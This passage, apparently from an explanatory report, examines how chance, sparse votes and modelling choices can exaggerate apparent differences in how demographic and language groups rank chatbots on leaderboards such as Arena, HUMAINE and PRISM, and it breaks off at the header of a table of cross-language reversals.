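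Pooled votes can even hide whether there are distinct groups. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two imaginary populations that choose among six models. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups hold a variety of opinions. Both populations produce the same pairwise results and therefore the same Bradley-Terry ranking, with a, b and c at the top. Everyone in the second population has one of those three as their favourite, but 40% of people in the first like those three least.

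## How to tell real group differences from chance

Two groups of raters with identical tastes will produce different rankings, because each casts a limited number of votes. If each group casts 400 votes on the same two evenly matched models, the 95% margin for the difference between the win rates the two groups give a model is about 7 percentage points. That is nearly 50 Elo points, more than the 26 points spanned by Arena's top ten. A finding that nurses and engineers rank models differently therefore proves little until someone checks how large a difference chance would produce.

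### Random groups of the same size

A platform might have 10,000 raters, 300 of them nurses. In the nurses' ranking, models are on average three places away from their positions in the pooled ranking. To test whether chance could produce a shift that large, an analyst draws 300 raters at random from the whole pool, fits a ranking to their votes and measures the average shift again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of shifts that chance produces. If 300 of the random groups have an average shift of three places or more, chance could easily explain the nurses' result. If only five do, chance is an unlikely explanation, although the nurses may differ in their prompts rather than their tastes.

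The random groups need the same number of people as the nurse group and about as many votes. The analyst should draw people and keep all of each person's votes, instead of drawing single votes. One person's votes tend to resemble each other, so a few heavy voters can make a group look distinctive. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French voting site compar:IA, similarly warns that resampling whole weeks of votes does not replace grouping them by user.

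Checking many groups also makes false positives more likely. An analyst who looks at 28 models in 22 groups makes 616 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 31 would look like real differences even if there were none. *What Wins a Vote?* corrects for its own multiple comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the reported findings are false.

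### Split-half reliability

A noisy ranking cannot correlate strongly with anything, including a second ranking from the same people. Split-half reliability measures this noise. The analyst divides a group's raters into two random halves, fits a ranking to each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Since each half has only half the data, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the full group's ranking from the correlation r between the halves:

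reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the rankings from the two halves of the nurses correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the nurses' full ranking is 0.67. Even if two groups have identical tastes, their rankings should correlate no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the engineers' ranking also has a reliability of 0.67, that maximum is 0.67. A correlation of 0.65 between nurses and engineers would then be close to perfect agreement, although it looks like substantial disagreement.

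### Likelihood-ratio tests

The likelihood-ratio test compares a single set of scores fitted to everyone's votes with separate sets fitted to each group's votes. The separate sets always fit at least as well because they have more freedom to match the data, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. To measure the improvement, the analyst takes the logarithm of the probability that each version gives to the recorded votes, subtracts the single-set value from the separate-sets value, and doubles the result.

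In the earlier example, group X chose model A 55% of the time and group Y chose it 40% of the time. How convincing that gap is depends on the number of votes:

| Votes per group | A's wins in X | A's wins in Y | Test statistic | Probability of a result this large if tastes are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 16 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 100 | 55 | 40 | 4.5 | 3% |
| 400 | 220 | 160 | 18.1 | 0.002% |

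With two models and two groups, the result is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. The threshold rises when the separate version has more scores to fit. With 20 models and five groups, the separate version has 76 extra scores, so the statistic would average about 76 from chance alone and would need to exceed 97 to be significant.

The test assumes that votes are independent, so 400 votes from 20 people are weaker evidence than the table suggests. It also doesn't measure the size of a difference. With 100,000 votes per group, a gap between 50% and 51% is highly significant but is only 7 Elo points. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, reports that profession significantly affects model rankings, but significance alone doesn't show how far the models move.

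### Partial pooling

A separate ranking for a small group is mostly noise, while a pooled ranking hides any real difference. Partial pooling is a compromise. It starts from the average across all groups and moves each group's estimate towards that group's own result, as far as the amount of data justifies:

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average)

The weight w is the variance of the real differences between groups, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, and two groups each rate a model 50 points above average. The first group cast 100 votes, so its result has a standard error of about 35 points. Its w is 0.25, and the estimate shrinks to 12 points above average. The second group cast 2,500 votes, so its standard error is about 7 points. Its w is 0.89, and the estimate shrinks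 only to 45 points.

The software uses the votes to estimate how much the groups really differ. If they differ no more than chance would predict, the estimate is close to zero, and the software moves every group's scores almost to the average.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses partial pooling for Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard. Each model has a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The software estimates all three together so that it doesn't attribute a preference to raters' politics when it comes from their age. For each trait, one number controls how large the adjustments are. The starting assumption favours small adjustments, typically around 17 Elo points, but the votes can override it.

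HUMAINE needs a method like partial pooling because each group made few comparisons per model. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, spread over 28 models. In the smallest group, each model had about 132 matches, so its win rate has a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points either way. However, partial pooling also shrinks real differences, so a small group with unusual tastes can look ordinary.

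### Asking the same person twice

Even with unlimited raters, two people's disagreement on a pair of answers might only mean that both find the choice difficult and would choose differently on another day. Researchers can find out by showing the same people the same answers again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. With so few people and comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

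We would expect a rate of 68% if people chose the answer they generally prefer 80% of the time, since they would pick it twice in 64% of cases and reject it twice in 4%. This ignores ties, which the participants could also choose. Two people with exactly the same tastes would also agree 68% of the time. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% between people in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early training work therefore don't prove that their tastes differed, although the tasks were different. It would be better evidence of different tastes if people agreed with themselves clearly more often than with each other.

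*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that individual raters gave very stable scores when judging how similar two answers were, but different raters' scores for overall similarity correlated at only 0.47. To test stability, the study showed raters some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the answers reversed so that a habit of favouring one side would not look like consistency. The raters were judging similarity rather than preference, but the same design would work for leaderboard votes.

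How inconsistent individual raters are in their preferences is still largely unknown. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that predictions of which model a rater will choose are only about 66% accurate. It says that measuring how much of the remaining error comes from raters' own inconsistency would require a retest study, which Prolific has not run.

### Votes that cancel out

Some statistics look like evidence of conflict between groups but would be just as high without it. One is the share of votes that cancel out because each vote for model A over model B is matched by a vote for B over A. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report that 72% of the decisive votes in an Arena dataset cancel out, but they acknowledge that without voter identities they cannot tell whether different people disagreed or the same people voted inconsistently.

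A shared preference of ordinary strength produces the same figure. If every rater has a 64% chance of choosing the better model, then 100 votes split 64 to 36. Each of the 36 votes for the weaker model offsets one for the stronger model, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The share that cancels is always twice the minority's share:

| Everyone's chance of choosing the better model | Lead in Elo points | Votes that cancel |
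|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 57% | 50 | 86% |
| 64% | 100 | 72% |
| 76% | 200 | 48% |
| 91% | 400 | 18% |

Two fixed camps would also produce a 72% cancellation rate if 64% of raters always chose A and 36% always chose B. Because raters with one shared taste and raters with two opposed tastes can produce the same rate, it isn't evidence for either. High cancellation is also normal when the models on a leaderboard are close, because votes cancel most when they are split almost evenly.

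Counting the model pairs on which two groups have opposite majorities is better, since it at least compares the groups, but chance affects this count too. If both groups choose A 52% of the time and each casts 100 votes, they will have opposite majorities about 38% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues count such reversals between Arena users who write in different languages. They limit the analysis to 23 models so that each pair has enough votes, which reduces the effect of chance.

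### Scores inflated by scarce data

A wide spread of scores can come from a shortage of votes as well as from agreement within a group about which models are good. If a model wins all five of its matches, a lead of 400 points over its opponents gives that record a probability of 62%. A lead of 800 points gives 95%, and 1,200 points gives 99.5%. A larger lead always makes the record more probable, so no finite score fits best under the Bradley-Terry model, and the score the software reports depends on when it stops searching.

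In small samples, it is common for a model to win or lose every match by chance. A model exactly as good as its opponents has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all six of its matches or losing all six. Among 20 such models, the chance that at least one does so is about 47%, treating their records as independent. Chance can also produce a large lead without a perfect record. A model that wins three matches and loses one against equally rated opponents gets an estimated lead of 191 points, even if its true lead is zero.

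Moondra and colleagues fit rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes and treat a wide spread as a sign of agreement. With 52 models, 50 votes would give each model about two matches. They compare their language groups with random groups, but this rules out a spread inflated by chance only if the random groups had equally few votes.

The usual remedy is a penalty on extreme scores. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which measures which sources AI agents favour, adds a small penalty that keeps the score finite for a source that wins or loses every comparison. It also combines sources with fewer than 15 distinct matched pairs into a single opponent. Like the penalty, partial pooling pulls extreme scores towards the average.

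### Personal rankings from 59 prompts

Unlike the 2025 release, an early Chatbot Arena dataset identifies each user by number. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used it to rank up to 20 models separately for each of 115 users with at least 25 votes. They measured how well each personal ranking matched the global one, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. They did this with the Bradley-Terry model and again with chess-style Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote.

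| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.55 to 0.75 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences from the crowd, and that a single leaderboard misleads them. Each user cast too few votes to support this. The average user wrote 59 prompts and compared two models on each, so each of the 20 models got about six matches per user. For users with 25 votes, each model got two or three. Even if every user preferred a model 64% of the time, it would win no more than half of its six matches for about 37% of users.

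Noise this large would greatly lower the correlations even if all 115 users had identical tastes. A score based on six matches has a standard error of roughly 140 Elo points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a personal ranking would correlate with the true one at only about 0.58. The correlation of 0.43 from the Elo ratings should be compared with roughly 0.58, not with 1. This rough calculation leaves some room for real differences between users, but much less than the raw correlations suggest.

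Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between their results is another reason to suspect estimation error. In the study's Elo system, a win over an equally rated model adds 16 points, so six straight wins add less than 100. The same six wins give a model an unbounded Bradley-Terry score. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual tastes, and that Elo smooths users towards the aggregate. But each user's Elo ratings come only from that user's votes, and every model starts at the same score. Smoothing would therefore pull the models towards a tie, which cannot create agreement with the global order. That agreement must already be in the votes, and the Bradley-Terry fits seem to have failed to recover it.

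The researchers also trained a neural network to predict a user's personal scores from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average user's scores, it reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they tested it on only 18 users and chose the network's design by how well it did on those same 18, so the result overstates how well it would do on new users.

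The study supports the more modest claims that active users ask about different topics and write in different styles, and that their own votes agree moderately with the global ranking. A few dozen votes are too few to establish one person's ranking of 20 models. A fairer test of personal tastes would be to create 115 artificial users, each with as many votes as a real user but drawn at random from the whole crowd, and check whether the real users' rankings differ more from the global ranking than the artificial users' rankings do.

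### Two votes that decided first place

A change in rank can also be misleading when the groups are large. Huang and colleagues searched a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes for those with the most influence on the ranking. Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a slightly newer version of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

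Both deleted votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have an outsized effect on the fit. Deleting a loss that was very unlikely under the formula removes almost a full expected win but no actual win, so the model's score has to rise until its expected and actual wins match again. This model had played more matches than any other in the dataset, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

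Huang and colleagues ran the same search on other arenas, on sets judged by AI models and on two sports:

| Dataset | Judge | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Humans | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Humans | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Humans | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
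| Search Arena | Humans | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Humans | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The search method is approximate and can miss smaller sets, so these numbers are upper limits. Basketball is also near the top, so this fragility isn't limited to chatbots or human taste. Ranking by confidence intervals, as Arena does, helped but did not solve the problem. Removing 29 of the human Chatbot Arena votes still changed which models tied for first.

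Removing votes at random changes rankings much less than removing chosen ones. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times from each dataset. The leader stayed first every time on every dataset except the human Chatbot Arena votes, where it stayed first in 77 runs. A lead that reverses in 23% of such runs is less than a tenth of its standard error. Two random halves of that crowd would disagree almost half the time about which version of GPT-4 was better, so if two demographic groups in this dataset had put different versions first, that would have been almost no evidence that their tastes differed. Comparing the groups' scores, with their margins of error, would be far more informative.

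## Age, ethnicity, politics and country of the rater

Two public projects record each rater's background and compare how different groups rank the same chatbots. Prolific's HUMAINE covers the US and UK in depth. PRISM, an academic dataset from a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford, covers many more countries but has far fewer people in most of them. In HUMAINE, rankings differ more by age than by ethnicity or politics. But a person's age or country barely helps predict which answer they will choose.

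### How HUMAINE compares groups

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models. They could vote only after at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or kept pasting the same message, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then chose a winner or a tie on each of four aspects of quality, and overall. The main ranking uses the overall choice.

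The 22 groups are specific to each country:

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

The researchers ran a separate tournament in each group, in which software favoured pairs of models whose result was hard to predict. A young Hispanic Democrat could enter three tournaments. The researchers then pooled all the comparisons and added the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a given rater, model A's advantage over model B is:

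advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + 0.58 × (adjustments for A − adjustments for B)

Skill is a model's general score. A model's adjustments are the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. The factor 0.58 is 1/√3, which keeps the three traits together on the same scale as a single trait. The advantage then determines the chance of each result:

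P(A wins) = e^advantage / Z

P(tie) = t / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−advantage) / Z

The number t reflects how often raters declare ties, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose model A's skill is 0.05 higher than model B's. Suppose also that the adjustments for raters under 35 are +0.10 for A and −0.05 for B, that those for raters aged 55 and over are the reverse, and that ethnicity and politics make no difference. For a younger rater, A's advantage is 0.05 + 0.58 × 0.15, or about 0.14. If about one comparison in ten is a tie, A wins 51% of the time and loses 39%. For an older rater, the advantage is about −0.04, so A wins 43% and loses 47%. Younger raters would therefore rank A above B, and older raters would rank B above A. The published overall ranking weights the groups by their share of the census population.

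### Magistral Medium's fall with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below it, a model's place depended more on who was judging. When Petrova and colleagues ranked the models using only one group's preferences at a time, models moved from their overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

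Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, is their main example:

| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1st | 5th |
| UK | 2nd | 10th |

The fall from first among young Americans to tenth among older Britons reflects differences in both age and country. From younger to older raters, the model drops four places in the US and eight in the UK. From the US to the UK, it drops one place among younger raters and five among older ones. Age therefore seems to matter more than country here, although the paper gives no margins of error for these rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked higher with age, coming first among older raters in both countries. Older raters declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

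A shift of 2.8 places can reflect a small difference in how much people like a model, because many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account covering 27 models, also found that age caused the most disagreement, but concluded that demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It found less disagreement between political groups than between ethnic groups, while the later paper found the reverse. The gap between 1.5 and 1.3 places is probably too small to interpret.

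### Whether chance explains the age result

The 22 groups are similar in size, so chance should move models about as far across ethnic groups as across age groups. The 1.3-place shift for ethnicity is therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, which would leave most of the 2.8-place shift for age unexplained.

The ceiling is less certain than it looks, because HUMAINE's partial pooling treats each trait separately. Suppose each group's result for a model has a standard error of 30 Elo points, which is about right for the smallest group. If the software estimates that ethnic groups differ by about 10 points, it keeps 10% of each group's difference from the average, which leaves 3 points of noise. If it estimates that age groups differ by 40 points, it keeps 64%, which leaves 19 points. The age rankings could therefore be much noisier than the ethnic ones.

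However, the software allows large adjustments for age only if the age groups' votes differ by more than expected by chance. Age therefore probably does affect the rankings, but 2.8 places is an uncertain estimate of how much, and the exact place of any one model in any one group is even less certain. Comparing the age groups with random groups would test the effect directly, but Petrova and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

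HUMAINE's results also leave other explanations open. HUMAINE does not adjust separately for country, so a general difference between American and British raters could show up as a difference in age, ethnicity or politics. It also leaves out sex, education and income, and acknowledges that these might matter. The formula does not include experience with chatbots either, which younger people may have more of. If experience explains the age gap, the gap could close as older people use chatbots more.

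The formula also assumes that the effects of the three traits add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative. The researchers checked this only for how often people declare ties, not for which models they prefer. In the US, the effects of age and politics were close to additive, and the interaction between them explained only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. In the UK, the interaction between politics and ethnicity explained about 50%, but some of those groups were tiny, with only 26 comparisons coming from Black supporters of Reform UK. With so few comparisons, a tie rate of 10% has a margin of error of more than 11 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the apparent interaction.

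### Weak predictions, visible differences

By June 2026 HUMAINE had grown to 51 models and 23,707 people, and Prolific concluded that demographics barely affect what people prefer or how they judge. That sounds like the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Prolific sells demographically balanced samples, so it had little commercial reason to play down the effect of demographics.

The 1% figure mentioned earlier covers age, country, education and ethnicity together. It is based on how much people write in optional comments, which is a measure of engagement. Prolific reports an association of about 0.05 between demographics and how people weigh the different aspects of an answer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Neither figure directly measures which model people choose.

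Prolific predicted raters' choices with 66% accuracy using features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and how well the answers met the user's goal. An AI judge that read both answers improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when it also saw the rater's past reasoning. Dividing raters into hidden groups with different tastes did not help. Using new features that an AI model proposed to explain people's choices made the predictions 1.4 points worse.

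Prolific suspects that prediction accuracy has a natural ceiling, because a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. The closeness of that figure to the 66% rate of correct predictions is weak evidence for a ceiling, because share of variance and prediction accuracy are different quantities.

Yet the same report finds clear differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific attributes this to the DeepSeek and Qwen models being stronger on substance and the Claude and GPT models on style.

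Both findings can be true, because a trait that barely predicts single votes can still change a ranking. Suppose a model wins 52% of its comparisons in the US and 48% in the UK. The rater's country would explain about 0.2% of the variation in votes on that model. But the model's rating would differ by 28 Elo points between the two countries, enough to move it three or four places on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are seven to nine points apart.

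The country differences could still be partly chance. If each country supplied half of the 50,769 decisive votes, a typical model appeared in about 1,000 votes per country. The difference between its two win rates would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, or 30 Elo points, so one model could easily move three places by chance. It is better evidence of a real difference when several models from the same developer move in the same direction, provided Prolific did not single out those model families because they had moved. The raters also chose their own topics, so Americans and Britons may have been asking for different things.

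### Rater types

According to Prolific, people differ more in how they reach a decision than in which answer they think is better. For 48,864 decisive votes, it compared the four ratings of specific aspects with the overall choice and found three broad patterns:

| Pattern | Share of votes | Ratings of the four aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | All favour the chosen model, with at most one tie |
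| Focus | 41% | Some favour the chosen model and the rest are ties |
| Flip | 17% | At least one favours the other model |

Prolific divided these patterns more finely and found that raters who made at least two comparisons repeated a pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. It then sorted the 2,386 raters who made five or more comparisons into five types. The two largest are "Selective Reasoners", at about 40%, and "Decisive Sweepers", at about 27%.

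For the pairs of models compared most often, win rates differ by 25 to 40 percentage points from one voting pattern to another. Prolific says this is far more than any demographic trait produces, but the comparison is uneven because Prolific calculates the voting patterns from the ratings themselves, whereas a trait such as age is known before the vote. Suppose model A writes better and model B reasons better. Votes in which only writing style counted will mostly go to A, because those raters have already marked A's style as better.

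Prolific accepts that its five types describe judgements rather than predict them, and that it cannot recruit people by type. A rater's history helped it predict whether that person would declare a tie, but not which answer would win. Prolific derived the types from only the tenth of raters who came back most often, and some of the consistency may come from how people habitually fill in the form. It is now giving past participants psychological questionnaires to see whether traits measured in advance work better than demographics.

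### PRISM's wider but thinner sample

In late 2023, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. PRISM and HUMAINE both used Prolific's panel, so their samples are not fully independent. PRISM's US and UK samples, of about 300 people each, matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and the rest of its participants came from 33 smaller country studies. The HUMAINE paper cites PRISM as evidence that diverse raters matter, but its bibliography entry for PRISM gives the wrong authors and title.

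Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two on any subject, two on the participant's values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models, told to use no more than 50 words, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a scale from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden. The researchers converted these ratings into wins, losses and ties. They ranked the models with a method related to Google's PageRank, in which beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

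The paper highlights these changes from the overall ranking:

| Group | Model | Change in rank | People from the region in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | PaLM 2 | Down 4 | 338 |
| Africa | Mistral 7B | Up 7 | 118 |
| Asia | Llama 7B | Down 7 | 60 |

The two largest changes come from the two smallest groups, as would tend to happen by chance. When the researchers drew 100 people at random from the whole sample, the results were so noisy that the top ten models came out roughly level. A group of that size provides only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models, and the Asian group was smaller. The paper also highlights the models that moved furthest out of 21, which exaggerates the typical effect. These shifts are therefore poor evidence that preferences differ by region. The regional labels are also imprecise, since 91 of the 118 people born in Africa were born in South Africa.

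PRISM is more informative about topics. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could choose any subject, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Different people also raised different topics. Of the many links PRISM tested between personal traits and topics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel than younger ones. HUMAINE's participants also chose their topics, so its age result may partly reflect differences in topic.

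A cleaner test would have many people judge answers to the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people did so for each of 2,582 prompts.

PRISM contains a few cases where several people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 cases where one person rated identical answers, the average gap was only 6 points. The two figures are not comparable, so the difference between them is not strong evidence that people have different tastes. The same person usually saw the identical answers side by side and had an obvious reason to score them alike. Different people may also use the scale differently, and many of the shared prompts were greetings such as "hello".

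### When one group chooses for everyone

PRISM also simulated what happens when a small group of raters picks a model for a whole population. Each run drew 10 to 100 people from the US or UK census-matched sample, found the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for non-white participants.

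The direction of these effects is plausible, but their size is uncertain. The simulation reuses the same few hundred people's ratings thousands of times, so a chance difference between the men and women in that sample would appear in every run.

No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample was the favourite in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others. Random choice among four would give 25%, so participants shared some preferences, but whichever model a group picked, most of them would often have preferred another.

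### What later studies found in PRISM

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A formula with no information about the person was right 65.8% of the time, very close to Prolific's 66% despite the different models and rating method. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, presumably because the software learned patterns from some participants that did not hold for others. The most useful personal information, people's written comments on their other conversations, raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, compared with 1.11 points for a better formula that still ignored the person.

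Chen and colleagues estimate that people do differ consistently in how much they reward certain features of an answer, above all its length. The average person prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers, but if those differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter one. Six conversations are too few to identify who those people are. Estimates of a person's taste from two random halves of their conversations had a correlation of only about 0.02. When the researchers simulated participants whose tastes differed by the estimated amount, the correlations were about as low, so the low correlation among actual participants does not rule out consistent differences in taste.

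Other studies find larger demographic effects, but on a different question. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight sets of safety ratings, including PRISM. Accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variation between raters by about 5% on average. Variation between raters is only part of the total variation in ratings. If it made up a fifth of the total, a 5% reduction would be 1% of the total, the same as Prolific's figure.

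In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), conservatives rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. Given the type of regression, the reported differences of 27% and 44%, respectively, are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves.

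Both studies measure whether a group gives higher or lower ratings in general. A group that rates every answer ten points lower still ranks the models in the same order, and such differences disappear when people pick the better of two answers. A group changes a leaderboard only if it likes some models more and others less than everyone else does.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personal preferences more directly by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years later. Each person compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which:

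| Version | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with extra tailoring to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement over the standard model came from training on the pooled ratings. Tailoring to the individual added a little at first, but after a longer conversation people were not significantly more likely to rank the tailored version first. The written descriptions contained each participant's demographics and, for some, a summary of past preferences. They made the model less popular than the standard one, largely because its answers became shorter.

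Participants also rated and ranked the four versions at the end of each conversation. The version they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. Some mismatches may come from tied or nearly tied ratings, but Kirk and colleagues treat this figure as a practical ceiling for predicting a person's favourite. When GPT-4o read the real conversations and simulated each participant using their demographics and stated values, it picked the same favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

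## Language and national culture

Arena's public data leave out voters' ages and countries but include the language of each prompt. Two 2026 studies used this to compare rankings across languages, and both report large differences. However, most languages have so few votes that chance could explain much of these differences. France and India have also set up their own arenas, and the French one offers a rough test of whether language causes the rankings to change.

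### Rankings by language family

Moondra and colleagues analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in LMArena's release of conversations from April to July 2025. They sorted the 116 prompt languages into families, such as Slavic and Turkic, and fitted a separate ranking to each family with at least 50 votes. The top five models in the ranking of all votes were three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. For each of these, the rank within a family differed from the overall rank by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which here means Arabic, Hausa, Somali, Maltese, Oromo and Afar.

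The paper does not give the number of votes per family, so readers can only estimate the effect of chance. In a family with 500 votes, each model would be in about 19 comparisons, and its score would have a standard error of about 80 Elo points. In the overall ranking, only 108 points separate first place from fifteenth. Even if speakers of these languages had the same tastes as everyone else, these errors would move the top five models roughly six to nine places on average. With 5,000 votes, they would move one to three places. Shifts of 5 to 14 places are therefore about what chance would produce in small families, and the average appears to count small families as much as large ones.

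Grok 4's last place is especially weak evidence. xAI released the model on July 9, 2025, and the data end on July 25, so it had about two weeks to collect votes. Arena shows new models more often, which may have partly made up for the short time. But if a model loses all of its few matches in a language, the Bradley-Terry formula puts it at the bottom, however good it is.

Moondra and colleagues rely heavily on the spread of scores. In the ranking of all votes, first and last place are 277 points apart. They report that grouping votes by language makes the spread two orders of magnitude larger, which would be nearly 28,000 points. A gap that large implies odds of about 10^69 to one that the first-place model would beat the last-place one, and no set of votes could justify such certainty. Such scores can occur when a model has played only a few matches and won or lost them all, and Moondra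 and colleagues mention no penalty to prevent this.

As a control, the paper also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and these rankings had a much narrower spread than those fitted to language groups. But the paper does not state how many votes the random groups contained, so a shortage of votes in the language groups could still explain the difference.

Each language's ranking also predicted that language's votes better than the overall ranking did, but Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores can match 50 votes almost perfectly without reflecting the speakers' tastes.

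Some groups had too few comparisons to rank models reliably. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The formula still ranked all four, which the paper acknowledges is a problem. Some language labels are also doubtful. Software may have misidentified short prompts as Klingon or Volapük, for example.

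Two of the paper's headline figures need correcting. The paper converts the 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website in May 2026 to a 53% chance that the first model wins. The standard formula gives 57%, because the Elo scale uses powers of ten where the paper uses powers of e. The 50-point gap also doesn't come from the votes the paper analyses. In the paper's own ranking, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, which means an 82% chance of winning by the standard formula and 66% by the paper's. The share of decisive votes that cancel out is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract and 72% in the body. Neither figure would be evidence of conflict between languages, because votes also cancel when everyone has the same tastes.

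Real differences between languages may still exist. Repeating the analysis with random groups the same size as each language group, and with a penalty on extreme scores, would show how much of the movement remains.

### Reversals between English, Polish, Russian and Chinese

Khalaf and colleagues used the same release but kept only 23 models and the four most common languages. That left 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. They then looked for pairs of models on which the languages had opposite majorities. These are the five pairs with the highest reversal rates:

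| Preferred in English | Preferred in Polish and Chinese | English votes | Polish votes | Russian votes | Chinese votes | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
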